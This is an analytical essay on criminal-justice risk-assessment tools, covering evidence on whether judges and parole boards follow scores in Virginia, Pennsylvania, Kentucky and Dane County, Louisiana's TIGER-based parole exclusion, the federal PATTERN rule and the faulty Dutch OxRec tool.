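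*How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (Kuziemko, 2013) compares Georgia's parole board with fixed sentences rather than with an instrument. In 1981, the state released hundreds of prisoners before the dates the board had planned, because its prisons were overcrowded. Those the board had intended to keep longer were more likely to return to prison, so the planned dates did contain information about risk. However, the board used guidelines that included a risk score, so the result does not show how well its members would have predicted without one.

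Kuziemko also measured how prisoners responded to the prospect of parole. From 1998, Georgia required people convicted of certain offences to serve at least 90 per cent of their sentences. Because the parole board could no longer reward these prisoners' progress with early release, they had less reason to change. They completed fewer rehabilitation programmes, broke more prison rules and reoffended more often after release.

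A binding instrument could have the same effect if it used only static factors, since nothing a prisoner did would lower his score. An instrument that gave credit for completed treatment would preserve some of the incentive, although prisoners might then attend programmes only for the points. Comparisons based on past cases miss this effect because they assume prisoners would behave the same way under either system. A formula tested on prisoners who were trying to impress a board might predict less well after it replaced the board.

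### Which tools have beaten which people

| Tool | People | Task | Better predictions or decisions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Lay people | Any new arrest | About equal | Laboratory |
| COMPAS | Lay people without feedback | New violent arrest | Tool | Laboratory |
| LSI-R | Lay people with fuller descriptions | Ranking people by risk | Tool | Laboratory |
| Purpose-built machine learning | New York City bail judges | Mainly missed hearings | Tool | Simulation |
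| PSA recommendation | Dane County judge | Cash bail or signature bond | Judge, on false positives | Calculation from a trial |
| Purpose-built machine learning | New York parole board | Releasing people without more arrests | Tool | Simulation |

The largest gains over real officials come from models that researchers built for the purpose with local data, not from the instruments most courts use. None of the rows in the table compares COMPAS or the LSI-R with sentencing judges.

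The gains over officials are also simulated. New York's judges and parole board never let a model make their decisions, and the PSA did not decide any cases alone in the Dane County trial. A simulation assumes that officials follow every recommendation and that defendants and prisoners behave as they did before. If officials can reject recommendations, the actual gain depends on which ones they reject.

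## How far do judges and parole boards follow the score?

Judges and parole boards follow the score less closely than critics of the tools have feared, at least in the few places where researchers have looked. Virginia's judges ignored advice to keep low-risk offenders out of jail or prison more often than they followed it, and a new forecast made little difference to how many prisoners Pennsylvania's parole board released. These averages don't show whether officials notice when a particular score is wrong.

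### What counts as rubber-stamping

An official rubber-stamps a score if she follows it regardless of what else is in the file. Researchers can test for this by checking whether her decision would change if the score were different, but not if only the rest of the file were different, for instance because the prisoner was now too ill to hurt anyone.

How often officials agree with a tool is not enough to establish either of these things. In the 943 Dane County bail cases that the judge decided without seeing the PSA, his decision matched its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Both favoured signature bonds, the judge in 75 per cent of cases and the PSA in 64, so they would have matched in 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 57 per cent of cases even if their choices had been unrelated. They agreed more often than that because both responded to some of the same facts.

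A better measure compares cases decided with the score to similar cases decided without it. The difference shows how much the score changes decisions, though not whether it improves them. Another measure compares people who score just above a cut-off with people who score just below it. The two groups pose almost the same risk, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cut-off must come from the risk band or the recommendation. This method measures the effect only for people near the cut-off.

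Researchers can also check the quality of overrides. Suppose 40 per cent of prisoners with a certain score reoffend when released, and the tool recommends refusing them parole, but a board releases 50 of them anyway. If 10 of the 50 reoffend, the board has picked well, but if 20 do, it has done no better than picking at random. Overrides are harder to assess when a board refuses parole to prisoners the tool recommends releasing, because researchers can't observe whether those prisoners would have reoffended if released (the selective labels problem).

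The most direct test for automation bias is to give officials some files with an obviously wrong score, such as a very high one for a man with hardly any record, and count how many officials notice. Nobody could do this with real prisoners, but an agency could do it in a training exercise. Genuine mistakes, such as the wrong tick on Glenn Rodríguez's form or the swapped formulas in the Dutch OxRec tool, are an accidental version of the test. The other measures cannot replace it, because a score with a small average effect may still mislead officials in the few cases where it is badly wrong.

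### Virginia's tick box

The most detailed evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, where the legislature voted in 1994 to abolish parole and keep violent offenders in prison longer. According to Judicature's *Assessing Risk*, the state adopted risk assessment to offset the cost, aiming to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison.

The working paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied what happened after the tool went statewide in July 2002. The tool applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points. If the total fell below the cut-off, the judge saw a tick on the cover sheet beside the words "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The score was further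 back in the worksheets, which gave no probability of reoffending. Judges could ignore the tick and pass the ordinary sentence without explaining why, because both sentences complied with the guidelines.

Judges diverted 44 per cent of the people with a tick and 16 per cent of those without one. That gap of 28 percentage points overstates the tool's influence, since judges would probably have been more lenient with many low scorers anyway. Comparing people just either side of the cut-off is more informative. Those who just missed the recommendation were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those who just qualified, and their sentences were about 23 per cent longer. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs that staff had adjusted scores to help people qualify and found none. If staff had been choosing whom to help, age, race and recent convictions might have changed abruptly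 at the cut-off, but they did not.

Judges responded to the tool. Sentences became about 7 per cent shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10 per cent longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason for a harsher sentence, which the legislature had not intended. Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change, and found no overall effect on the incarceration rate or the average sentence.

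If judges were locking up riskier people in place of safer ones, reoffending should have fallen. Instead, Stevenson and Doleac's main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years of sentencing. Most of the other definitions of recidivism they tried showed no clear change. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

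The tool's influence also faded. The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Judges diverted 45 to 50 per cent of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35 to 40 per cent by 2017. They may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or paid less attention once the training sessions were over. One judge compared using the tool to going to psychics, and only half of the judges in a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite said they always or almost always considered the results.

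Prosecutors, as well as judges, responded to the score. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and prosecutors often have the assessment when they negotiate the sentence. Staff completed an assessment in only about 70 per cent of the cases that appeared eligible. Part of the shortfall is due to limitations in the data, but the state's sentencing commission told the researchers that staff were more likely to skip the assessment when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence, which left no score for officials to follow or override.

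### Which defendants the judges spared

Virginia's judges departed from the tool systematically, showing more leniency to young defendants, women and unemployed people. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. The tool counted youth against defendants, adding 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for having served five or more adult jail or prison terms.

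After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 points. Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from most of the tool's effect. It also limited the benefit the tool could have had for public safety, because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending.

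Whether this was a mistake depends on what a sentence is for. Judicature describes *limiting retributivism*, an influential theory by the criminal law scholar Norval Morris, in which what an offender deserves sets an upper limit on punishment and courts may consider risk only below that limit. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a man of 35 has a reason to punish the younger man less, even if he is more likely to reoffend. This defence of leniency is weaker at parole, because the court has already fixed the punishment.

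The departures by race are harder to defend. Among defendants not recommended for diversion, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Racial disparities in sentencing did not measurably change statewide, although the data could not rule out sentences up to 12 per cent longer for Black defendants. In the half of courts that responded most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants'. Black defendants' higher scores explain part of that increase, and judges' greater willingness to excuse high scores for white defendants explains another part.

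Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether the overrides reflected better information about risk. They built their own prediction model and checked whether judges tended to divert the people it rated as safer than the official score implied. They found no such tendency, which is good evidence that judges were not using the written record to correct the tool. However, their model relied on recorded facts, much like the official tool, so it could not detect anything useful that a judge learned in the courtroom.

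### Pennsylvania's parole board

There is much less evidence on parole. Pennsylvania's board began receiving random forest forecasts in 2012, after parolees had murdered several people, including two police officers. Each forecast predicted an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or no arrest. It came with a reliability rating of low, medium or high, based on how consistently the forest's decision trees predicted the same outcome.

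During the first six months, some forecasts arrived too late for the hearing. Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, used these delays as a rough experiment. Among 14,283 prisoners at their first parole hearing, the board released 62 per cent when it had no forecast and 58 per cent when it had one. Berk also compared the board's decisions with the late forecasts, which it had not seen. The table shows the share of prisoners with highly reliable forecasts who were paroled.

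| Forecast | Nonviolent current offence: board did not see forecast | Nonviolent current offence: board saw forecast | Violent current offence: board did not see forecast | Violent current offence: board saw forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Arrest for a nonviolent crime | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

For prisoners serving time for violence, the forecasts made almost no difference to the board's decisions. The board was much more likely to release people with favourable forecasts whether or not it had seen them, so agreement between forecasts and decisions doesn't show that the board followed the forecasts. The board already had a score from the LSI-R and other risk tools that used much of the same information. Berk's study therefore tests the effect of adding another score and doesn't show how the board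 would have decided with none.

One row of the table does not fit Berk's conclusion that release patterns stayed the same. Among prisoners who were forecast to be violent but whose current offence was not violent, the board released 54 per cent when it did not have the forecast and 39 per cent when it did. Board members may have taken the forecast seriously because nothing else in the file suggested violence. A forecast could be most useful or most misleading in such cases. Berk does not give the number of prisoners in each row, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

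Berk then asked whether the board had begun releasing different people. He trained a model on decisions the board made with forecasts and used it to predict how the board would have decided earlier cases if it had seen forecasts for them. The model predicted that the board would have refused 17 per cent of the people it had paroled and paroled 48 per cent of those it had refused. With a release rate of 62 per cent, the model disagreed with the board in about 29 per cent of cases. Model error alone could produce that much disagreement, because Berk's models of the board's decisions were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Berk warns against taking the figures literally and says only that the forecasts might have changed many decisions, but even that goes too far.

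Berk's most favourable finding is that arrests fell after most hearings had forecasts. Among 10,381 parolees, the odds of an arrest under supervision, compared with no arrest, fell by 19 per cent for nonviolent crimes and 34 per cent for violent crimes, which implies that the share arrested within two years dropped from roughly 35 to 30 per cent. But this part of the study compares earlier hearings with later ones, so any other change in supervision or policing at about the same time would look like an effect of the forecasts. A fall of that size is also difficult to explain if the board was releasing much the same kinds of people as before. Berk suggests that discussions about the forecasts may have led members to read the rest of the file more carefully. That is possible, but he had worked on the forecasts he was evaluating, and the drop in arrests needs confirmation elsewhere.

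### What happens at bail

Bail judges have also resisted recommendations. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial in Kentucky rose from 63 to 67 per cent after the state made risk assessment mandatory. The share would have risen by 37 points instead of 4 if judges had followed every recommendation. The median judge overruled the presumption of release without money bail about two-thirds of the time.

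Uneven use can create a racial gap even if no judge treats people differently by race. Stevenson and Doleac cite bail research by Stevenson and by Alex Albright in which racial disparities grew after courts adopted risk assessment, largely because some regions used it more than others. For example, if judges in mostly white counties follow advice to release people and judges in counties with more Black defendants do not, white defendants across the state will benefit more.

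A new risk assessment policy took effect overnight in a large Texas county, so Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) could compare defendants just before and just after the change in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*. Release without a cash payment rose by 6.5 per cent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted longer than two months. As in Virginia, the tool had its greatest influence when it was new, so an evaluation of only the first month would have missed the decline.

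The randomised trial in Dane County is the strongest test. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judge followed the PSA about 70 per cent of the time when he could see it. He agreed with it at least as often when he could not. Seeing the PSA did not significantly change his false positive or false negative rates for new arrests. He may still have used it, improving some decisions and worsening about as many, and a small improvement could go undetected in a trial of this size.

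An average can also hide large differences between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 bail judges, which used random case assignment to assess the quality of their overrides. Some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The researchers then collected details from case reports that the algorithm had not used, and found that the better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. The evidence is tentative because the study covered so few judges, but it is a reason not to treat all overrides alike. A rule that made overriding harder for everyone would also restrain the judges who do it well.

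### Experiments with scores

Laboratory studies can measure a person's forecast before and after they see the score. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. People have no reason to change a prediction that the advice supports, so this figure may understate how often they give way when they disagree. If participants had initially disagreed with the algorithm in 28 per cent of cases (an invented figure), a change in 7 per cent would mean that they gave way in a quarter of their disagreements.

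Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw a risk assessment predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm itself. Judged on accuracy alone, they relied on the tool too little. Seeing the assessment lowered false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect among high-risk defendants differed by race. A tool can therefore reduce people's mistakes overall while changing how they treat one group relative to another.

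In a 2019 experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, practising judges considered hypothetical cases. Stevenson and Doleac report that providing a risk assessment widened the gap between sentences for poorer and better-off defendants, and suggest that the information may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. Because the control group differed only in not seeing the score, the experiment is good evidence that the score changed the judges' answers. It is weaker evidence of how judges act in court, where a defendant stands in front of them and a lawyer can dispute the assessment.

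### Why officials follow a score, or don't

The best-supported explanation is that officials respond to an explicit recommendation on the front page. In Virginia, people on either side of the cut-off had nearly identical scores but differed in the recommendation ticked on the form. Judges' ability to follow the advice also depends on practical matters. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia's judges divert low-risk defendants more often in counties that offer an alternative, such as mental health treatment.

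There is some indirect evidence that fear of blame influences how judges use scores. Judges may face public anger if someone they release commits a serious crime, but rarely for jailing a harmless person. Virginia has a separate tool for sex offenders, which can only raise the recommended maximum sentence, by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. Yet after courts began using it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 per cent. Stevenson and Doleac think that a low score gave judges some protection if they were lenient, and several judges told them so. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. The tool gave no probabilities, so judges probably hadn't just learned from it that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought.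 However, the sample was small, and nobody has tested the hypothesis by varying how much protection a score provides.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments that show it in professional judges, but not with risk scores. Virginia's sex offender form comes close to a real example because it shows judges a higher maximum for people who score above a cut-off. Sentences were about 34 per cent longer for people just above the first cut-off. But the higher maximum also allowed judges to impose a longer sentence without giving written reasons, which could explain the increase as much as anchoring does.

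Heavy workloads could plausibly lead judges and parole boards to follow the score, but this has not been tested. A parole commissioner with 30 files to read in a morning has an obvious reason to rely on the score alone. General research on automation bias has found that workload and thinking style affect how people respond to automated advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that whether these findings apply to judges is a subject for future research.

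Stevenson and Doleac raise the possibility that officials may also use a score selectively, citing it when it supports what they already wanted to do and ignoring it otherwise. Officials would then override the score often but still mention it in many written decisions, and a reader of those decisions would greatly overestimate the tool's influence.

### Is there evidence of over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges rely too much on the tools. They think the null result in Dane County, the frequent overrides and the fading effect in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias. This is a fair description of average behaviour in the courts researchers have studied. The bail trial and the Virginia study would probably have detected judges who simply did what the tool recommended.

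Older studies suggest somewhat larger effects, but the later studies are better designed and deserve more weight. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which would lower an incarceration rate of 50 per cent to about 39 per cent. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would lower a rate of 30 per cent to about 27 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe both reductions as small, but the reduction in incarceration is not. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. An agency that adopts a tool often changes other policies at the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count the effects of those changes as effects of the tool.

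The 2026 review's reassuring finding of modest effects has limits, most of which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge. The finding concerns bail and sentencing, and the good studies cover a few tools, overwhelmingly in the United States. In Catalonia, according to Singh and Castillo, psychologists, social workers and lawyers on the prison staff use RisCanvi's risk levels to support their evaluations, which judges consider when deciding on parole. If the staff defer to the score, a judge who never looks at it may still be following it, and counting the judge's overrides would not detect this.

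Judges who often override a tool can also show automation bias. A judge who rejects half of a tool's recommendations could be accepting the other half without reading the file. To find out, researchers would have to examine cases where other information should have changed the decision, which they can create by planting errors. The field studies in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Dane County did not test for this.

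It also matters whether the tool recommends leniency or caution. In Virginia and Kentucky, the tools mainly recommended leniency, and a cautious judge could ignore them at little risk to herself. For a parole board that sees a high score, the cautious choice is to follow it. If the score is wrong, the prisoner stays in prison and the mistake never becomes visible. Researchers know least about how officials respond to scores in that situation.

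## How can a score replace a decision that a person is supposed to make?

A score can decide an outcome without any official choosing to defer to it. A legislature can bar people with certain scores from parole hearings, as has happened in Louisiana, so that the parole board never meets them. A score can also reach a judge as part of a probation officer's advice, as has happened in the Netherlands, where it looks like the officer's own opinion.

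### Louisiana cancels the hearing

Calvin Alexander was due to appear before Louisiana's parole board in September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to say he was no longer eligible. TIGER, the state's risk prediction tool, had rated him a moderate risk, and under a new law only prisoners rated low risk could go before the board.

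TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. ProPublica traces it to a 2014 federal initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. The state's corrections department and Louisiana State University built it with a $1.75 million federal grant. Keith Nordyke, one of its developers, said prisons were supposed to give the people at highest risk the most counselling, therapy and job training. In 2018 officials began using the scores in parole decisions as well, as one consideration among several. Governor Jeff Landry signed the new law in March 2024, and since 1 August that year a moderate or high rating has ruled out a parole hearing. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically.

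A change of purpose like this matters because the right threshold depends on what happens to the people above it. Suppose a prison thinks that failing to help someone who goes on to reoffend is ten times as bad as putting someone through an unnecessary course. By the earlier formula for weighing errors, it should offer the course to anyone with a risk above about 9 per cent. A parole board that thought releasing a reoffender was twice as bad as holding a harmless person would set its cut-off at 33 per cent. Both ratios are invented, but a "moderate" band that started low enough for offering courses would include many people whom the parole board's rule would release. The corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about how it uses the tool.

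Another problem is that the score is based mostly on a prisoner's past, including his crimes, work history, age at first arrest and any earlier parole revocations. It does not include anything he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. Revocations count heavily, and Alexander had once broken the terms of his parole for a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew. He is one of the roughly 13,000 prisoners with a moderate or high rating.

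Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history, but his hearing was in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and the state had revoked his parole twice. Prison staff had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and two dollars' worth of sugar. His warden told the board how hard he had worked on his addictions, and one member asked whether TIGER might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to parole him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

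The two cases illustrate what the law removed. The board could hear evidence about Allen that the score left out, but no one can now present such evidence about Alexander. Allen's success does not prove that TIGER was wrong about him, because a man with, say, a 40 per cent risk will probably stay out of prison. Reporters looking for a contrast with Alexander would also have had little reason to choose someone who had failed.

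Former members told ProPublica that before the 2024 law, some of their colleagues would not parole anyone with a moderate or high score, even when the law allowed it. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board, gave more weight to disciplinary records and completed programmes. A prisoner's chances therefore depended partly on who heard his case. The 2024 law ended that inconsistency by applying the stricter members' practice to everybody. Keith Jones, another former member, asked why there should be a parole board.

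### How much of the fall in parole is due to the score

The number of people paroled in Louisiana has fallen by 78 per cent, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years*. TIGER does not account for all of this decline.

| | Two years before January 2024 | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Paroled per 100 hearings | 48 | 26 |

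Both the number of hearings and the parole grant rate fell. If only the number of hearings had fallen, and the board had still paroled 48 in every 100, it would have released about 343 people. If only the grant rate had fallen, it would have released about 463.

TIGER can explain part of the first change but hardly any of the second. The law excludes people with higher scores, which should have left the board with lower-risk cases and led it to grant parole more often. Other changes pushed the rate down. Parole now requires a unanimous vote, whereas a majority used to be enough in some cases, and Landry has appointed five of the seven members. Two of his appointees have voted for release in only about 21 per cent of their cases, roughly half the rate of the chair, whom his predecessor first appointed. Because the vote must be unanimous, the release rate in the cases those two members hear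 cannot exceed about 21 per cent.

Requiring a unanimous vote would reduce releases even if no member were reluctant. Suppose three members each vote for release in 60 per cent of cases, independently of one another. A majority would favour release in 65 per cent of cases, and all three would favour it in 22 per cent. Real members read the same file and tend to agree, so the actual effect must be smaller, but it is probably still large.

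Ray Soileau's score did not prevent him from getting a hearing. He was serving 14 years for punching his mother and fighting the police who came to arrest him, among earlier crimes. His mother asked the board to release him, and so did the assistant chief of the police department that had arrested him. The board voted four to one in favour, with two Landry appointees in the majority, but the vote had to be unanimous. The old rules would also have required a unanimous vote, because he had assaulted an officer. Under the new rules he must wait five years to apply again instead of two.

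The fall in hearings also has several causes. Prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence, up from one. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, points to a 2017 law that made more people eligible. Once the board had dealt with them, he says, a larger share of those who remained had committed violent or sexual offences. He has a professional interest in defending the board, but the timing partly supports him. Before 2024 the board paroled about 36 people a month. At that rate it would have released about 250 in the seven months before the TIGER rule took effect, more than it released in all of Landry's first two years. Parole had therefore slowed considerably before the score could bar anyone.

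ProPublica reports that the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of TIGER risk scores between 1 August and 13 December 2024. If the board would have granted parole in 48 per cent of them, the rule kept roughly 34 people in prison. Releases fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six a month over that period, or about 115 fewer people in total, so the cancelled hearings would account for a little under a third of the drop. The true share could be lower, because people with moderate scores had probably done worse than average at hearings, or higher, because the 70 do not include people who never got a hearing date.

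### The case for the Louisiana rule

State Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended it on grounds of efficiency, telling a committee in February 2024 that the board received so many unrealistic petitions that the most deserving prisoners had to wait. However, the board's annual reports show that it heard 40 per cent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That is fairly strong evidence that the board was not swamped by petitions, but it is not conclusive, because a slower board could hear fewer cases and still build up a backlog. The number of people waiting would settle the matter. McMath did not answer ProPublica's questions.

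Even if there was a backlog, the remedy went further than necessary. The board could have used TIGER to decide the order of hearings, taking low-risk prisoners first and the others as time allowed. That would have addressed McMath's concern about deserving prisoners, and Alexander would have waited longer for a hearing but not lost it.

Landry's own argument was about safety. He blamed lenient sentencing and early release for violent crime and said that released prisoners "come back into the system again and again". In the state's figures for 2023, 40.3 per cent of people released at the end of their sentences returned within five years, compared with 22.2 per cent of those released on parole. (Louisiana State University's higher figure for parolees, 42 per cent, must cover a different group or period.) The gap suggests that the board was choosing with some success, which is a reason to doubt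 that it needed replacing. It does not prove that parole reduces reoffending, because the board chose the people it expected to do well. Supporters could reply that 22 per cent is still too many, but that would be a reason for a stricter board as much as for a score.

The rule will probably do harm inside prison too, as Georgia's did when it took away the reward for good conduct. Alexander told the reporters that other prisoners had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026) report in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* that the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, predicts the rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require an estimated $2 billion for new prisons. The forecast covers the whole rollback, including the abolition of parole for new cases, so TIGER is responsible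 for only part of the predicted growth and spending.

### A federal gate with a way round it

The American federal prison system also makes earlier release depend on a risk level, but less strictly. Under the First Step Act of 2018, eligible prisoners earn time credits by taking part in approved programmes. They can use the credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement, or to start their supervised release up to a year early. To do so, they normally need a minimum or low risk level on PATTERN, the Bureau of Prisons' risk instrument, at their most recent assessments.

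A prisoner in a higher band can petition the warden. The warden may approve the transfer after finding that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk through programmes, and is unlikely to reoffend. Some exclusions apply regardless of score. For instance, people convicted of certain listed offences cannot earn the credits, and people with a final deportation order cannot use them.

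Alexander would have had two advantages under the federal rule. PATTERN includes items that a prisoner can change, such as programmes completed and recent misconduct, and staff reassess people regularly, so a moderate rating need not last. He could also have asked a named official, the warden, to review his case. But a warden takes the blame if an approval turns out badly, and can point to the score to justify a refusal. If wardens seldom approve petitions, the federal score would be almost as decisive as Louisiana's.

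### The Dutch advice that nobody checked

Dutch judges and the probation officers who advise them are free to disregard a risk score. Even so, courts and prosecutors received figures from a faulty tool for about seven years before anyone found the faults.

The instrument was OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. Officers had to complete it for every person they wrote an advisory report on, whether a suspect, a convicted person or a prisoner. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 investigation by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). OxRec uses thirteen facts, including age, income and drug misuse, to estimate the probability of a new offence within one or two years. For offending in general, a two-year risk below 30 per cent counts as low and one above 50 per cent as high.

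Researchers at Oxford had built the tool from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. In a test on 15,401 Dutch people, its AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.68 and it greatly overestimated their risk. The developers scaled every prediction down to fit the Dutch average but kept the Swedish weights. The probation service also redefined eleven of the thirteen facts. In Sweden, for example, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children.

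The software also contained mistakes. Since its launch in 2018, the program had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, which put prisoners' risk too low and other people's too high. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. The service had left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so officers had nowhere to enter it and the program treated everyone as free of it. Because the original tool raises the risk for such illness, the scores of people who had it were too low.

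The inspectors estimated the combined effect by running every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, through OxRec both as its developers intended it and as the service had programmed it.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026), like other Dutch coverage, reported that about a quarter of the advice contained a wrong assessment. The simulation's figure was 21 per cent, for general reoffending only, and was a share of possible answers, not of real reports. The simulation gave a married woman with a high income and two years in prison the same weight as an unemployed young man awaiting trial, though officers see far more people like him. Multiplying 43,500 by 21 per cent would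 therefore not give the number of people placed in the wrong band each year.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. In the simulation, 75 per cent of the general predictions were too low, and the headlines said that the tool had often underestimated risk. But three of the four detention lengths on the form are six months or more, and the swapped formulas lowered the predicted risk for people who had spent that long in prison. If most real reports were about people who had not been in prison, overestimates may have been more common than the headlines implied. In that case, more of the harm would have fallen on suspects than on the public.

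Most of the errors were too small for an officer to notice in a single case. The average underestimate was 4.9 percentage points and the average overestimate 6.2, though a few errors exceeded 15 points. The officers' failure to notice them is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, and much stronger evidence that the people running the system were at fault. The inspectors found that the service had too few software tests to catch the errors, no regular validation and no person or body in charge of its algorithms.

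### What the officers were told

The service's policy was that OxRec should support an officer's judgement, not replace it. The service had good reasons for using a tool. Officers rarely find out whether the people they assess reoffend, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes, and the service wanted to limit the influence of gut feeling. But the training went beyond the policy. A podcast for staff described an officer's own judgement as being as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that, when OxRec rated someone low risk and the officer thought medium, the officer could check how close the percentage was to the boundary and adjust their judgement accordingly.

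The podcast's comparison of officers to a coin toss was unfair. Even untrained people in laboratory studies predict reoffending somewhat better than chance, and OxRec's AUC of 0.68 in the Netherlands was only moderate. An officer who believed the podcast would have had no reason to trust her own doubts about a score.

The software added to the pressure. An officer first gathered information on matters such as work, housing and attitudes, then completed OxRec, saw the result and was immediately asked for a final judgement. The percentage and the band went into the report automatically. An officer could depart from the result but had to give reasons. Five officers whom the inspectors interviewed differed on how much OxRec influenced their assessments. Some said that it counted as much as their own estimate, left them with less to think through and justify, and could decide doubtful cases. Others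 said that they still had to explain their assessment in full and could disagree with the tool.

Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's result in 78 per cent of cases. As with the bail judge in Dane County, this does not show how often they followed the tool. Researchers at the Free University of Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the final judgement, and that OxRec was the most important factor for violent reoffending. They did not think it was decisive overall. But an officer's view and the score both depend on facts such as past offences, so the study may overstate how much the score influenced officers' judgements.

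Asking officers to record their own estimate before they saw the score would have been a simple safeguard. It would have reduced the score's influence on their judgment and let anyone count afterwards how often officers changed their minds, and in which direction.

### From the officer to the judge

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid did not investigate how often officers adopted a wrong result, or how prosecutors and judges used the advice that followed. It found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec's estimates, but Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments. In ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering*, a spokesperson for the judiciary's council said that judges weigh all the facts and that probation advice is certainly not the only basis for a sentence. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that software was passing sentence, but a judge who weighs the advice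 carefully may still be relying on OxRec for the part about risk. She would see an officer's conclusion and a score that agreed with it, and could easily mistake them for two independent opinions.

In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to parliament, the state secretary regretted the errors but said nobody could determine afterwards whether they had led officers to different advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed. This is true of any single report but less convincing for all of them together. According to the inspectors, the service has kept data from its assessments since 2018 and could have used them to refit the tool. Researchers could recalculate those scores correctly, identify the people who had been put in the wrong band, and compare the advice about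 them with the advice about similar people whose band had been right. The comparison would not show what any individual had lost, but it would show whether the errors had affected the advice overall.

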